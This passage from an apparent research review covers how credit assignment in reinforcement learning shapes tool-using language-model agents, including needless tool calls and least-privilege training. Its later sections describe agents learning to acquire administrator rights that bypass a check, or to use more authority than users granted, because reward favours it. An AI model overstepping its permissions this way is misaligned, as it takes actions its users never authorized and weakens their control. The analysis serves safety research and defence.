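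### Needless tool calls in trained agents

Kumar and colleagues provide the clearest measurements of needless actions. Their method, CARL (competence-aware reinforcement learning), splits each episode at the points where the agent writes a tool call, extracts information from the result, or gives its final answer. A value network (the critic) estimates the chance of a correct answer at each split. Each segment's credit is the change in that estimate, as in RUDDER, except that the last segment's credit is the actual result minus the estimate before it.

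The reference point for credit also matters. If each segment's credit were the final result minus the estimate at its start, no segment in a successful episode could get negative credit, because the result is 1 and the estimate is at most 1. A successful episode could then never discourage a needless search within it. Using the estimate at the next cut instead of the final result allows negative credit.

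To measure needless tool use, Kumar and colleagues selected about 370 questions that the untrained model had answered correctly at least once in five attempts without tools. They compared CARL with two versions of Search-R1, an earlier system that trains models to use a search engine. All three started from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training method | Tool use on questions the model could answer alone | Accuracy on those questions | Tool use on other questions |
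|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 with GRPO | 87.5% | 75.1% | 96.2% |
| Search-R1 with PPO | 82.6% | 77.2% | 95.4% |
| CARL | 38.6% | 87.0% | 97.8% |

CARL's agent mostly skipped the search where it could do so safely. The average number of tool calls per question shows the same pattern. On 2WikiMQA, a set of two-step questions that the model can often answer from memory, CARL made 1.21 calls and Search-R1 with PPO made 1.84. On MuSiQue, where nearly all questions require a search, CARL made 3.28 and Search-R1 made 3.48.

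These results don't show how much of the difference came from credit assignment. CARL also replaces raw search results with the model's own extract and places its cuts differently, and Kumar and colleagues state that the comparison with Search-R1 doesn't isolate the effect of credit assignment. They also ran controlled tests with a 3-billion-parameter model in which only the credit calculation changed. Scoring every segment against the final result instead of the next cut lowered average accuracy over five benchmarks from 48.0% to 40.9%. These tests report accuracy but not tool use, so they don't show whether the credit calculation affects the number of needless calls.

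The definition of "needless" is also broad, since a model that answers correctly once in five attempts would often benefit from a search. A search that made no difference would get a credit of 0, so training would not discourage it. The large drop in tool use therefore suggests that many of the extra searches did harm, for example by bringing in misleading passages. If so, CARL removed mistakes, and the result is little evidence of whether it would remove habits that are merely useless.

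Before training CARL's agent, Kumar and colleagues trained the critic on episodes in which they told the model to use a tool and episodes in which they told it not to, for questions of both kinds. When actions always occur together, these forced episodes supply the comparisons that an agent with fixed habits no longer produces. Even so, the critic's estimate rose after only 79.4% of successful extractions and fell in only 72.1% of cases where the agent lost an answer that the search had found.

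Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Every Step Counts*, trained agents that answer questions by querying a database. Their method, FineStep, gives each query a reward of 0 if it is invalid or repeats an earlier one, and otherwise 1 plus the share of the correct answer's data that the query returned. It combines this reward with a discounted share of the final result. FineStep's agents used fewer turns during training and had the lowest rate of invalid or repeated queries among the five methods tested. That rate was 1.8% with a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.4% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

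FineStep penalizes invalid and repeated queries directly, so the drop in these queries is not evidence about how well credit from outcomes works. When Dai and colleagues removed the separate query rewards from the step credits and kept only the discounted final result, the smaller model's accuracy on their main benchmark was 65.97%, compared with 66.23% for GRPO, which gives every step the same credit. Dividing the final reward more finely was thus no better. A valid, new query would also earn a reward of 1 even if it were completely irrelevant.

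Whole-episode reward can discourage useful tool calls as well as encourage needless ones. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) proves that, in a version of GRPO for multi-turn tasks, the total credit on tool-call tokens is negative exactly when failed attempts contain more such tokens per turn than successful ones. Suppose six of ten attempts succeed, each attempt has four turns, and the successful ones use 40 tool-call tokens per turn while the failed ones use 60. Each token gets a credit of +0.82 in a successful attempt and −1.22 in a failed one. The successful and failed attempts each contain 960 tool-call tokens in total, so the total credit is 960 × 0.82 − 960 × 1.22, or about −390, even though most attempts succeeded.

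Failed attempts often contain more tool calls because the agent tends to retry after an error. In a 3-billion-parameter model that used code to solve math problems, total tool credit was negative in most training batches. The agent kept calling tools at about the same rate, but a growing share of its calls failed to run.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* proposes TACA, which adds a constant to the credit of all tool-call tokens in a group whenever their average credit is negative. TACA also compares the results of attempts that used a tool with those of attempts that answered directly, and retrains the model on tool calls from earlier successful attempts. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 28.6% to 33.2%, and the agent continued to use tools. But the added constant raises the credit of needless and necessary calls equally. Only the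 comparison between attempts with and without tools tests whether using a tool helped, and it tests tool use as a whole, not individual calls.

A related problem arises when an attempt ends with a written summary for the user. *SLCA-GRPO* (2026) describes cases in which the summary and the tool calls got the same credit, so a correct summary hid a wrong or inefficient sequence of calls, or a poor summary led to penalties for correct calls.

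### Useful for which reward?

All of these methods measure usefulness by the reward that the designers chose, regardless of whether the user intended or authorized an acquisition. Suppose an agent can do its task with ordinary write access, which succeeds 80% of the time, or with administrator rights, which succeed 90% of the time because they bypass an unreliable check. If the agent chooses each half the time, administrator rights have an advantage of +0.05. An accurate credit method would find this small difference sooner than a noisy one, so better credit assignment could make the agent learn to overreach sooner.

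Identifying an acquisition is therefore not enough to reduce it. A designer who doesn't want the agent to use administrator rights has to change the reward or block the action. With a penalty of 0.2 for each use, the advantage of the administrator rights becomes −0.05. Penalizing every access request would be cruder. A penalty of 0.1 would leave the ordinary write request well worth making, since access is worth 0.4, but it would remove requests that help only slightly.

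Penalties work slowly on established habits for the same reason that established acquisitions receive little credit. If the agent writes its note 95% of the time and each note now reduces reward by 0.01, writing the note has an advantage of −0.0005. Leaving it out has an advantage of +0.0095, but this happens in only one episode in 20. *TrajEvolve* (2026) combines hindsight credit with a separate penalty of this type. It lowers the reward of a successful episode according to the share of steps that a trained classifier labels redundant, so the result depends on whether the classifier correctly identifies useless steps.

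Two recent benchmarks test whether agents use more access than a task requires. *FORTIS* (2026) tests whether an agent chooses the minimum necessary capability among several valid options. In one failure it describes, a model treats a missing optional feature as permission to use a more powerful tool. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) provides training scenarios with a sufficient low-privilege tool and a riskier one with broader access. The low-privilege tool sometimes fails for unrelated reasons, so the agent has to learn to retry it before using the riskier one. An ordinary success reward would favor the riskier tool in those cases if it failed less often.

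Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,500 tasks and audited each action before it ran and again from its observed effects. In 2,896 episodes on 500 new tasks, the rate of excess-authority errors, in which an agent uses authority that the user didn't grant or the task doesn't need, fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, and the share of episodes that succeeded safely rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. These figures come from one selected training run. Tu and Tu conclude that such training adds a layer of control but doesn't replace permission gates and isolated environments.

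The improvement came from telling the agent which uses of authority were excessive, not from dividing the reward for success more accurately. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a credit-assignment method, with the reward unchanged, makes an agent request unneeded access more or less often. In a simple experiment, researchers could train the same model with whole-episode reward and with one of the step-level methods, then count requests for permissions that the tasks don't require. They would need to include tasks where extra access is useless and tasks where it helps but the user hasn't authorized it, because accurate credit should have no effect on requests for useless access but should increase requests for helpful, unauthorized access.
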